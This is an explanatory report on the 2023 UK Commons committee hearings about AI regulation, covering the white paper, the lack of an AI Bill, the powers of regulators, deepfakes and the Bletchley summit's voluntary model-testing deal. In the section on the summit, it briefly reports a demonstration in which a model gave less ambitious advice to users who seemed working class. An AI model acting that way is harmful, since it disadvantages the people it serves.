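# Ministers' and officials' evidence to Greg Clark's Commons committee on AI regulation, 2023

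## What the committee had asked the government to do

In November and December 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the UK government about how it meant to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The committee, chaired by Greg Clark, a Conservative MP and former cabinet minister, had by then spent a year on the subject. On 8 November it heard Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for an international summit on AI safety, and Emran Mian, a senior official. On 13 December it heard Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, and Sarah Munby, the top civil servant in Donelan's department. Most of the questions related to a policy paper that the government had published that March and the committee's own interim report of August.

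A select committee is a group of MPs from several parties whom the Commons appoints to scrutinise one government department. This one examines the "expenditure, administration and policy" of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The government created DSIT in February 2023 and made it responsible for AI policy. Six of the committee's eleven members that summer were Conservatives, four were Labour and one was from the Scottish National Party, so the governing party had a majority.

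Select committees work through inquiries, in which they invite written submissions and then take oral evidence. Witnesses answer members' questions, usually in public, and a clerk's office publishes the transcript. Burges Salmon's *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry* notes from the committee's website that an inquiry "usually" ends in a report. The government replies to the report in writing but need not do what it recommends. A select committee cannot pass laws or give departments orders, and its main leverage is that a minister has to explain a refusal on the record.

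### The March 2023 white paper

A white paper is a document in which a British government sets out the policy it intends to follow, often before legislating. The one at issue here was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which came out on 29 March 2023 over Donelan's signature. The government proposed to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A chatbot that summarises a long article, Donelan wrote in the foreword, poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. It followed, on this view, that the regulators who already knew each field should deal with AI inside it, and the government ruled out a new AI regulator. It asked the existing ones to apply five principles:

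- **Safety, security and robustness.** Regulators would issue guidance on matters such as cybersecurity and point firms to a way of managing risk.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** Regulators would say what firms should disclose about a system's purpose, data and logic.
- **Fairness.** Each regulator would work out what fairness means in its own sector.
- **Accountability and governance.** Regulators would determine who answers for compliance.
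- **Contestability and redress.** Regulators would tell people whom AI had harmed where to take a complaint.

Teams inside government would support the regulators by carrying out what the white paper calls central functions. They would monitor how well the arrangement worked, assess AI risks across the economy, watch for new trends in the technology, back trial schemes for new products, inform businesses and the public, and keep British practice compatible with foreign rules.

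None of the principles had legal force. The government argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and slow its own response to changes in the technology. After a first period of implementation, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. Regulators would have to take the principles into account but could still judge how they applied. The government thought this would strengthen regulators' mandate while leaving them flexibility.

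The due-regard duty, which mattered a great deal in the later hearings, was a proposal, and the UK government's consultation page lists it among the matters on which the government wanted comments. The white paper says that the government would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the principles were working without it. Donelan (2023) used weaker wording in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, her covering letter to Clark on the day of publication, writing that a duty "may be required".

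The government attached a timetable to the rest of the plan.

| Time after publication | What the government said it would do |
|---|---|
| Within six months (by the end of September 2023) | Respond to the consultation; issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance; publish an "AI Regulation Roadmap" for setting up the central functions; study whether key regulators could apply the principles |
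| Six to twelve months (by the end of March 2024) | Agree with partner organisations how to deliver the first central functions; encourage key regulators to publish their own guidance; publish proposals for monitoring and evaluation |
| Twelve months or more | Deliver a first version of all the central functions; publish a draft register of AI risks for consultation; publish the first monitoring report, including any need for new law; reconsider whether an independent body should run the central functions |

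The last row is hard to reconcile with what the committee later asked for. The first formal review of whether the principles needed a law behind them was due no earlier than spring 2024. Putting the duty into law sooner would have meant legislating before the government had the results of its own trial.

### From the launch to the interim report

UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched* records that the committee, then called the Science and Technology Committee, announced its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few hours before Liz Truss resigned as Conservative leader. The members wanted to examine how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate AI, and the government's plans. They expected a white paper by the end of that year, but it came four months after the 25 November deadline for written evidence.

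OpenAI released ChatGPT before the hearings began, which made a rather specialised inquiry topical. The committee received more than 100 written submissions and questioned 24 people on six days between January and May 2023. They included academics, executives from Google, Microsoft and BT, a science teacher, the heads of the actors' union Equity and the trade body UK Music, and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. The members decided to publish interim findings because the speed of development had made the debate "less theoretical, more significant, and more complex". Eight of them, five Conservative and three Labour MPs, agreed the text on 19 July, and the minutes record no votes against any part of it. The committee published it on 31 August.

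Its verdict on the white paper was friendly but impatient. Setting up new regulators takes time, the committee reasoned, so relying on the existing ones was "a sensible starting point", at least at first. But the approach was "already risking falling behind the pace of development of AI". The members also doubted whether separate regulators could cover everything without a stronger coordinating centre. To show what "everything" meant, they listed twelve challenges that any system of AI governance had to meet:

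1. Bias: AI can introduce or perpetuate unacceptable biases.
2. Privacy: it can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want.
3. Misrepresentation: it can fake a person's words, opinions or conduct.
4. Access to data: few organisations hold the very large datasets that powerful AI needs.
5. Access to compute: few can afford the computing power.
6. Black box: some systems cannot explain their results.
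7. Open source: publishing code may spread innovation, while keeping it private may make harms easier to regulate.
8. Intellectual property and copyright: some AI tools draw on other people's work.
9. Liability: the law must settle who pays when a third party does harm with AI.
10. Employment: AI will disrupt jobs.
11. International coordination: the technology is global and the rules are national.
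12. Existential risk: some people think AI a major threat to human life.

Clark told reporters that the white paper's five principles were "at a higher level of abstraction" and that the items on the committee's list were more concrete, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation* (2023). That is fair, but the list identifies problems and mostly leaves the answers open. The committee conceded that the best responses were not always obvious yet. On the twelfth item, existential risk, it took no side. It set the white paper's description of such risks as "high impact but low probability" beside a warning from Matt Clifford, then a government adviser and soon to be one of the committee's witnesses, that within two years AI models could pose threats that "could kill many humans".

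### A Bill, a gap analysis and a summit

Three of the interim report's requests shaped the hearings that followed. The most urgent was for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech. That speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads, opens each session of Parliament and lists the laws the government plans to pass in it. Sessions usually last about a year, and the committee expected the one beginning in November 2023 to be the last before a general election. If the government did not introduce a bill in that session, a new Parliament would have to start afresh, and an AI law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. Computer Weekly reported Clark as saying it would be "galling" to lose the chance merely because "we are timed out".

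The committee wanted the government to move quickly largely because Britain was competing with other rule-makers. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and bans some uses outright. The members feared that if Britain passed nothing for three years, the EU's rules could become the standard that companies followed everywhere, and would then "be hard to displace". They thought a Bill would help Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, who wanted the UK to lead on AI governance. They asked for little in it, at minimum the government's own due-regard duty. They called that duty a "commitment" which by itself justified a Bill, but the white paper had attached conditions to it, so the word was too strong. The formal recommendation was also loose about timing. It asked ministers to confirm whether AI legislation would come in "the next Parliament",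 although the committee had argued about the next session.

The committee also wanted a gap analysis, a review of whether existing regulators had the money, staff and legal powers to apply the principles. The white paper had used the phrase for its work on tracking new trends in AI. It also planned a separate study of regulators within six months, with no explicit mention of new powers. Powers were the committee's main concern. Clark gave reporters the example of copyright. Courts know how to deal with someone who passes off another person's song as their own, but there was little case law on a new composition that draws on hundreds of thousands of contributors.

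There was good reason to suspect gaps in regulation. The government had admitted in the white paper that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, which could make enforcement uneven. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had done a gap analysis of its own in July 2023 and found that "large swathes" of the economy, including recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated. The competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct authorities already worked together voluntarily in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Several contributors to the inquiry praised the forum, and the trade body techUK suggested expanding it, but its four members could hardly represent every sector in which people use AI.

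Third, the committee wanted its twelve challenges to form the basis of discussions at the AI safety summit that Sunak had announced in June, and wanted the government to invite as wide a range of countries as possible. It also proposed a separate forum in which democracies could protect one another against hostile users of AI. This was a broad agenda for a meeting that Sunak had said was about "the most significant risks".

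Clark had already questioned the Prime Minister about AI on these points on 4 July 2023, at one of the Prime Minister's occasional appearances before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the select committee chairs. In the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Sunak named four kinds of risk: upheaval in society and the economy, deliberate misuse, models that can take actions in the real world, and capabilities that nobody yet understands. Asked whether the summit was for allies or for everyone, Sunak spoke of bringing together people who were thinking about AI "in a similar way". Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, took the session as a sign that the summit would be modest.

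The Prime Minister's most important answer for the later hearings was on whether a British approach to AI would need primary legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament. "I think we can probably do lots of this without legislation," Sunak said, and the committee quoted him in its interim report. He thought it was too early to say what the safeguards would look like, but imagined that the first stages would be getting access to the models and evaluating their safety. The government's body for that work was the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team led by the investor Ian Hogarth with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

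Sunak and the committee were to some extent talking about different things. A government can test a company's model without a new law if the company agrees. This includes pre-deployment testing, which looks for dangerous capabilities before the developer releases the model. But a statutory duty on regulators requires legislation. Sunak's answer was therefore a reasonable account of how to begin on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but it left the white paper's proposal for regulators largely unchanged.

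### The King's Speech and the four witnesses

The King's Speech on 7 November 2023, the week after the Bletchley Park summit, contained no AI Bill among its 21 bills, according to Kennedys' *The King's Speech 2023* (2023). The UK government's *The King's Speech 2023* (2023) included a sentence on AI, promising to "continue to lead international discussions" so that the technology is developed safely. The Institute for Government, a think tank, listed AI among the areas where ministers had set out an approach but did not intend to legislate at that stage. The committee protested the day after the speech in a statement that Wired-Gov published as *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023).

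Clifford and Mian came before the committee that same morning, mainly to discuss the summit. In its notice of the meeting on the UK Parliament website, the committee compared the Bletchley agenda with the twelve challenges and "the real world effects of AI right now". Sunak had appointed Clifford as one of two representatives for the summit, a job that ended that Friday. Clifford also ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. Mian was a permanent official, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of that day records that Clark disclosed at the start that he had once worked with Mian in another department. Clifford could explain what the government had tried to do at Bletchley but more than once left questions of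 wider policy to others, and neither witness could commit ministers to a law.

Donelan, the Science Secretary, had presented the white paper to Parliament and sat in the cabinet that settled the King's Speech, so she could answer for both. Munby, as permanent secretary, ran the department's staff and could say how far the work with regulators had got. Clark noted at the start of the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December that both had held their posts since DSIT was created in February. The government had replied to the interim report on 16 November, so they also had a written position to defend.

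Donelan was the only minister to give oral evidence to the inquiry, and she did so that morning, nearly fourteen months after its launch. The interim report lists 24 witnesses, none of them ministers. The closest thing to a ministerial view in the evidence up to that point was a written submission from two departments that DSIT has since replaced in this field. No minister appeared in the autumn either. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* shows that the committee heard from the four DRCF regulators and the forum's chief executive on 25 October, and then from Clifford and Mian.

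## Why there was no AI Bill, and whether regulators could cope

The government's plan depended on existing regulators being able to handle AI, so the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned them on 25 October 2023, two weeks before Clifford and Mian appeared. All four members of the DRCF thought their powers broadly adequate. Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, explained that Ofcom's statutes cover services such as broadcasting and telecoms whatever technology runs them (transcript, Q539). John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, saw "in no sense, a regulatory lacuna" (Q602). Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority was also satisfied with its powers (Q612).

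Closer questioning revealed some gaps in regulators' powers. Clark asked who would deal with deepfakes, recordings or images that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. Dawes answered that Ofcom could act against a broadcaster but had no general remit over disinformation (Q545–546). The Online Safety Bill, due to become law the next day, would require platforms to tackle foreign interference in elections. To protect free expression, Parliament had decided not to name disinformation as a harm in its own right (Q547).

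Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) called the digital markets Bill then before Parliament "in good shape". He did not mention that its power to investigate algorithms did not extend to the parts on competition and consumer protection until the Labour member Dawn Butler invited him to add to the Bill (Q562–563). Clark complained of "a kind of sluggishness" (Q578). Edwards had not specifically compared the ICO's powers with the white paper, though he thought a gap analysis of the whole economy was a "really important task" (Q614).

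Dawes also pointed out that the due-regard duty would not give regulators any new powers, a distinction that tended to get lost in the later hearings. She was "not quite sure" what putting the principles into law would do about deepfakes, since Parliament would still have to give some regulator the job (Q549). There were therefore two possible Bills, one to create the duty and one to fill gaps in powers, and an argument against one did not necessarily apply to the other.

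The regulators were cautious about resources. About 50 of Ofcom's roughly 1,350 staff were specialists in data science and machine learning, which Dawes considered enough for now (Q541–542). But the Treasury had held the budget for most of Ofcom's work flat in cash terms for years, and Ofcom would need more money if the government asked it to do more on AI (Q543). Hayter said that the CMA's budget would have to grow tenfold to match technology companies' salaries (Q596).

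The DRCF was not an obvious way to bring in the other regulators either. Three of its members had founded it and invited the fourth, and Clark likened it to a "private members club" (Q625–627). He wondered why the medicines regulator was not in it. Kate Jones, the forum's chief executive, replied that a new member would need enough in common with all four existing ones (Q630), and Edwards added that no regulator had been "knocking down the door" (Q635). Edwards also cited a government review that found an AI company might have to deal with 27 or 30 regulators, too many for a permanent forum (Q623). These were sensible reasons to keep the DRCF small, but doing so left most of those regulators without a comparable place to coordinate.

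### Mian's reason: no evidence of a gap

On 8 November Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, asked Mian why the government did not think an AI Bill necessary. Mian replied that "we have not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with the risks they face (Q722). He supported this mainly with examples of regulators already at work. The ICO had taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions, the CMA had published an initial report on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and the medicines regulator was working on AI in healthcare (Q705). He said the government would reconsider if regulators reported harms they lacked the powers to address. When Crouch asked whether he was ruling out an AI Act, Mian said it was not an official's place to do so (Q723).

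Clark asked what the claim was based on, starting with the ICO, the regulator about which Mian was most confident. He asked whether it had all the powers it needed, and Mian said that "our assessment at the moment" was that it did (Q716). When Clark asked to see the assessment, Mian hesitated, worried about duplicating what the ICO had already published. Clark said he wanted the department's view, and Mian agreed to cover the point in the white paper response or in a letter (Q718–720).

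Clark asked which regulator was responsible for stopping deepfakes from disrupting elections, and Mian named the Electoral Commission (Q731). Asked whether it had the necessary powers, Mian first said he would have to come back with the detail, then that the white paper response would address the question, and that he did not have the answer "here and now" (Q732–734). The King's Speech had been the day before, and Clark said the decision to leave out even a small Bill must surely have rested on an assessment that none was needed (Q735). Mian called that the view "at the moment" and confirmed that there were no plans for legislation.

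Mian's position relied on a lack of evidence, which is weak support unless someone has looked for the evidence. Someone apparently had for the ICO, but the department had not finished looking at the Electoral Commission, with a general election due within little more than a year. Hayter's remark about algorithms a fortnight earlier, which he made only under pressure, was already a small piece of evidence against Mian's position.

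Clark then made the argument more generally. Parliament had given each regulator its own statutory powers, and AI had changed very fast, so he said it would be "the most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if none of the regulators' powers needed even a tweak (Q737). This argument rests on probability rather than on any particular gap, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says there are no gaps.

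Mian replied that many uses of AI were familiar, and that a cyber-attack was still a cyber-attack if a model had helped to write it. He also said the law was already changing. The Online Safety Act had just given Ofcom new powers, and Bills on digital markets and data protection were before Parliament. Clark's point would have "absolute force", he said, if the framework had been static for ten or twenty years. Given the changes under way, he considered whether to legislate further a "finely balanced" judgement and thought it made sense to test the new powers first (Q737–740).

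Clark thought the second reply proved his case, and he was largely right. He argued that if Parliament had needed to update the powers of Ofcom and the CMA, it would be extraordinary if regulators with no Bill in progress needed nothing (Q740). All three of Mian's examples concerned members of the DRCF, so they were not evidence about the medicines regulator or the Electoral Commission. Mian's reply justifies waiting to see how Ofcom and the CMA got on, but not delaying checks on the other regulators.

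Clifford supported Mian with a different argument. He suggested that, outside the most capable general-purpose models, the impact of AI is "one of scale rather than one of kind". The public wants medicines to be safe whether a human or a machine designed them, he argued, and the medicines regulator needs new skills but no new powers to ensure this. He assumed that the Electoral Commission could likewise already intervene against a doctored photograph of Clark, but admitted that he knew nothing about the Commission (Q740).

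The medicines example works because that regulator already has authority over the product. The photograph is a weaker example. If no regulator has authority over a fake, AI makes that existing gap matter more, since many more people can now produce convincing fakes. Clark granted that the regulators might turn out to have the powers they needed, but the committee thought it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it" (Q741).

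### The reply of 16 November and the slipping date

Clark wrote to Donelan two days after the hearing (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Letter to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2023). Her letter to him on AI governance is dated 24 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence*, 2023). The letters did not settle the question of gaps, and Clark raised it again in December.

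The government's formal reply to the interim report came between the two letters. The committee published it on 16 November as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2023). The government agreed with the committee's twelve challenges, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, a law firm's summary. It declined to "rush to legislate", preferring to learn first what AI could do, what risks it carried and how governments might act on them. It cited the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute and its work with the leading AI companies in support.

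Eight days earlier, Mian had said that the regulators had what they needed. The written reply instead argued for learning more before passing a law. It also relied heavily on frontier AI, although the committee had asked, at a minimum, for a duty on ordinary regulators.

For much of the detail, the government referred the committee to its forthcoming response to the white paper consultation, which was repeatedly delayed. CMS's *UK government publishes delayed update on AI policy* recounts that the response had been due by the end of September, but the government held it back until after the summit. On 8 November Mian understood that Donelan hoped to publish it "this year" (Q727), and Wiggin found the same promise in the reply of 16 November. On 13 December Donelan said it would come "in the coming weeks". When Chris Clarkson, a Conservative member, asked whether that meant January, February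 or was "more of an aspiration", she denied that it was an aspiration and promised "the beginning of the new year", but would not name a day (Q765–766). By then the committee was waiting for the response to learn about the Electoral Commission's powers, the gap analysis and the government's next steps on regulation.

### Donelan and the one-clause Bill

Clark opened the December hearing by asking whether there would be an AI Bill during the session, and Donelan said there would not. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, she added that the government was "not afraid of legislation" and that every nation would eventually have to legislate. But she said passing a law took about a year on average and the next generation of models would arrive within six months, so the government had acted faster by other means, chiefly by setting up a body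 to test the models (Q756).

Clark reminded Donelan that the government had expected, in its white paper, to introduce a statutory duty on regulators, and asked why it would not legislate for that now. She said that the government did not want to rush and get it wrong, or to stifle innovation, and pointed to some member states' worries about the EU's AI Act (Q757).

Clark then asked how it would stifle innovation "if there was a one-clause Bill" requiring existing regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles. Donelan replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway and that the principles were meant to bring consistency, and she promised further thinking within weeks (Q758). When Clark asked again what the problem would be, she said the duty was "only one aspect" of what people might want in a law (Q759). He pointed out that the government itself had said this duty would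 be needed. She accepted that "eventually we will have to get to that point", but thought it would be "very peculiar" to pass a one-clause Bill on that alone, since a government legislating on AI would surely tackle other issues too (Q760).

Donelan would not say whether she therefore envisaged a broader Bill than the white paper had, because the government had settled neither the contents nor the timing (Q761). When Clark returned to the white paper's wording, Donelan said that it did not promise a law within that Parliament or say that the duty would be introduced on its own. She agreed with Clark that it said "when parliamentary time allows" (Q763–764).

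Donelan's innovation argument does not work against the Bill that Clark described. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies, and a badly drafted obligation could deter a small company. Clark's clause would have required only that regulators consider principles the government was already asking them to apply. If the principles themselves threatened innovation, the fault lay in the government's white paper. The clause might have affected innovation indirectly if regulators had become more cautious for fear of breaching the duty, but Donelan did not argue this.

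The speed of the technology is not a good argument against the clause either. It might well have been unwise to write detailed rules for models that did not yet exist, but a duty to consider safety, fairness and transparency hardly depends on what the next model can do, and it would not have delayed that model's testing. Donelan's remaining objection is that one clause was not worth a Bill of its own. This objection is about how Parliament organises its business, but it has some merit, given Dawes's doubt in October about what the duty would achieve.

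Donelan could have made the better argument that the white paper's trial of the principles had not yet finished. Instead she accepted that the duty would come eventually, which went further than the white paper.

Donelan's position was compatible with Mian's, since regulators might have enough powers today and still need a law in a few years. But a gap analysis that found missing powers would have removed Mian's reason for having no Bill without affecting Donelan's, because she already accepted that a law was coming and argued only about when.

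Some members agreed with the government. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, said ministers had been right to leave legislation out of the King's Speech. He complained that everyone was calling for a law but nobody could tell him what should be in it (Q781). However, the due-regard duty was one specific measure that a law could have included.

### Staff, money and the gap analysis

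Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked how many people in DSIT worked on AI. Munby said about 120 worked in dedicated teams, in a department of "a little over 2,000" (Q770–771). That is about 6 per cent, not counting teams such as online safety that spent much of their time on AI. This was a serious commitment for a department less than a year old, but these were civil servants in Whitehall, so their number is little guide to whether a regulator could investigate an AI system.

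The white paper had proposed a central function to link the two. Donelan said it was already growing inside DSIT. Clarkson asked whether it was a separate regulator, and Donelan replied that it was "a support function, in essence" (Q767–768). She said a standalone AI regulator would take a long time to set up and would duplicate other regulators' work, because AI was in every sector (Q769).

Beyond this, Donelan's main evidence of support was £2 million for the DRCF, which she mentioned three times (Q768, Q774, Q777). If this was the government funding Edwards described in October, it was for a joint advice service for companies with new products (Q623). The service may be useful, but the money would not pay for many investigators, and it went to a forum of four regulators. Clark asked who would decide which others should join. Donelan confirmed that the forum was "self-selecting" and said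 she was open to other arrangements if gaps appeared. Munby added that regulators concerned with employment or education were already meeting to discuss AI and did not necessarily need a formal structure (Q775).

Asked whether the department had begun the gap analysis that the committee had recommended, Donelan told Stringer that such work was "very much at the heart" of what the central function did (Q772). When Clark asked whether the government would publish it with the white paper response, the answer was weaker: "We have not done it as formally as you are identifying" (Q776). On whether it should be formal, Donelan said that the work had to be constant, because AI was changing so fast that an analysis done now might be "totally different" in a few months (Q777).

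Munby said the department was going through all the regulators systematically, asking each about its capabilities and powers, and that the answers changed as the conversations went on. A regulator that hired more expertise sometimes found it no longer needed a power it had thought it lacked. Most regulators already had laws framed around outcomes, so they usually needed guidance. Data protection law, for instance, already required fairness, and it was for ICO guidance to explain how to achieve it with more sophisticated data. She said that if she could name "exactly the three gaps", the government would act on them (Q777–778).

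That is a plausible account of how such a review proceeds, and it gave the committee more than Mian had been able to, but it does not explain why the results had to stay inside the department. An ongoing review can still produce findings as of a given date, and the white paper had promised regular monitoring reports. Clark compared the situation to the pandemic, arguing that systematic preparation matters more when nobody knows where a threat will come from. He asked whether the department could share the analysis and keep it up to date. Munby would say only that "there may come a point" when it was appropriate to share more (Q778). The committee therefore had to take the government's word that the regulators' powers were mostly sufficient.

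### Deepfakes and the next election

A fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, swearing at length had circulated that autumn. In the last part of the AI session, Clarkson asked whether DSIT had considered if the Electoral Commission needed more powers to deal with such fakes (Q808). Five weeks earlier, Mian had said that the white paper response would cover this. Donelan now said that the Security Minister, who led a cross-government "defending democracy taskforce", would look further at the law. She also said that the Commission had "a great deal of power already", but did not say what those powers were.

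She argued, much as Clifford had, that AI amplified an existing risk because convincing fakes no longer required expensive software. The remedies she mentioned were technical and voluntary. Companies might watermark AI-generated material or build tools to detect it, and the government was discussing with social media companies what they would agree to do once an election was called (Q808).

Clarkson suggested making other platforms follow Meta, which required advertisers to say when they had used AI. Donelan replied that the greater danger was a crude image or video that people shared without paid promotion (Q812). She was probably right, and Dawes had explained that Ofcom had no general power to act in such cases.

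Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative, asked about timing. She thought the local elections in May were a good opportunity to try out some protections before a general election, and said the worst outcome would be excellent solutions that arrived two months too late (Q817). Donelan could not speak for the taskforce's timetable because another department led it, but said something with the social media companies would be in place "relatively soon" (Q818). Asked whether anything would be working by May, she gave no commitment (Q820–821). Clark then asked whether the protections would be ready for the general election or whether that election would be a trial too. Donelan said she expected "robust mechanisms" to be in place by then (Q822).

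In October Fletcher had asked Dawes about the same recording of Starmer. Dawes agreed that nobody in the country could order social media companies to take it down (Q558). The Online Safety Act would let Ofcom hold the largest platforms to their own rules on disinformation, but the detailed codes would take time to write, and Ofcom would not have those tools before the next general election (Q557). Donelan's robust mechanisms would therefore have to rely on the Electoral Commission's existing powers, voluntary agreements with platforms, or watermarks and detectors, which she acknowledged many critics expected people to get round (Q819).

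## The summit, frontier risks and the AI companies

Mian accepted that the existing system of regulators left one gap, on safety, and said this was why the government was investing so heavily in testing frontier models (Q706). The size of that gap depended on what the government meant by safety. Clark had opened the November hearing by asking Clifford for the definition of safety used for the summit (Q655).

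Clifford began by saying that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the new models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment generally makes models more capable, but not even their makers can predict what a new one will be able to do. He then gave a two-part definition, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The first part was what powerful systems can do, who has access to them and how to limit that access. The second was whether a system's actions match its user's intentions. A model that helps a terrorist plan an attack would fail the first test but pass the second, because it does what its user intends.

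Clark asked separately about bias, which does not fit clearly under either part. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied (Q657). He had already classed election interference and misinformation as safety risks (Q656). He later described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice if the person asking seemed to be working class (Q688).

Other governments had not necessarily agreed. Clifford named the breadth of "safety" as one of three big questions that Bletchley had left open (Q666). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions bias in a general passage about AI, but on frontier AI it concentrates on deliberate misuse and loss of control. Clifford's answer was therefore broader than the summit's main concern, and Clark used it later that morning.

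### Four results from Bletchley

Asked what the summit had achieved, Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. He claimed four results that were more substantial than that (Q658–659).

In the summit's declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, set out a common view of what frontier AI is and what risks it carries. When Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford said it was a communiqué and created no formal obligations (Q685).

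The same countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award. Clifford compared it, with some hesitation, to the work of the UN's climate science panel. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, worried that a report needing so many countries' involvement would be out of date immediately. Clifford answered that this was why the next summit was only six months away, and that the report should appear just before the next generation of models (Q692). Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio's group would summarise existing research, which could give ministers better evidence for deciding whether to pass a law, but would make no policy recommendations.

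The third result Clifford listed was an agreement with nine AI developers on testing. The fourth was that South Korea and France would hold further summits. He admitted this "may sound facetious" as an achievement but thought it important for keeping governments to their promises. The Korean event was smaller than he implied. Donelan's written statement to MPs the next day, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), described it as a "mini virtual Summit".

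### What the developers agreed to

The government relied more on the testing agreement than on any other result. Clifford explained the need for it using the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent six months testing before release, mostly by itself. He thought this was responsible, but said that a private company does not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. OpenAI also had little competition at the time, and he expected commercial pressure to make such a long delay much harder next time (Q659).

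Nine companies attended the session on testing. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the British added Mistral, a French developer of open-source models, and Elon Musk's AI company (Q699). The G7 governments and those of a few other "like-minded" countries also attended. Bell asked whether China had refused to sign. Clifford said the organisers had never meant to include it, because Chinese and Western developers served separate markets and the tests required close co-operation on security (Q660–663).

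Clifford described an agreement under which the companies would let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Governments would get the same form of access as the public. They would test a chatbot as a chatbot, and if customers would be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), the testers should be able to do so too (Q664). The government was not asking for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run or alter it independently, and Clifford said the tests did not require them (Q687). In reply to Stephen Metcalfe, he said the developers would not use the testers' inputs in future models, so a test could not teach a model anything dangerous (Q665).

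He told Butler that the statement from the summit's second day showed the companies had agreed to provide this access (Q686). The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is vaguer. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that models "developed within their countries" were evaluated externally. The text does not mention access or set any consequence for a developer whose model does badly. The reference to countries was also awkward for Britain, since most of the companies were American. The text does cover harm to society as well as extreme risks, and testing both before and after release. Donelan's written statement referred to company commitments to allow pre-deployment testing by the AI Safety Institute, but did not give their wording.

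None of this had legal force. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," Clifford said, though he believed the companies had signed in good faith (Q687). The following day, Donelan assured the Commons that "there will be pre-deployment testing" of the models due within six months (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Labour's Matt Rodda had asked her what would compel a new company to join the scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped co-operating. She replied that the agreement was "monumental" and only the start of a process, but named no means of compulsion.

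A voluntary agreement was defensible as a first step, because the next models would be released before Parliament could pass an Act. But Clifford had argued that competition would tempt companies to cut short their own tests. It would also tempt them to cut short the government's. Sunak seems to have seen this problem. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reports that he said at the close of the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, although it was better for now to move quickly without laws.

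### Whether Britain was behind

Clark did not doubt the value of the work on frontier models, but he complained that Britain was neglecting the AI people were already using, while the Americans dealt with both. During her visit for the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris had announced a US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would write technical guidance for regulators considering rules on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content. Clark asked whether the British institute would do the same (Q707).

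Mian thought it was too early to say, but suggested that the institute could, for example, study whether AI made the financial system less stable and pass its findings to the regulators concerned. He could have been firmer, because the government had promised to share the institute's findings with regulators in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published six days earlier.

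Mian then cited a standard under which public bodies record how they use algorithms as a British achievement (Q708). Questioned by Clark, he confirmed that it was voluntary. Clark said that it had produced only six reports in more than a year and that the white paper did not mention it (Q709–711). Mian agreed that there was more to do.

For contrast, Clark described a draft White House memorandum by the president's budget director, Young (2023), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It would require each federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, as IAPP's *White House OMB issues AI memorandum to federal agencies* also reports. Clark read out some of the uses of AI that these officers would have to cover, including facial matching, predicting reoffending, asylum decisions, catching students who cheat and screening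 tenants. Donelan had said that Britain could move faster than the US, but to Clark, Britain looked "very much behind" (Q711–712).

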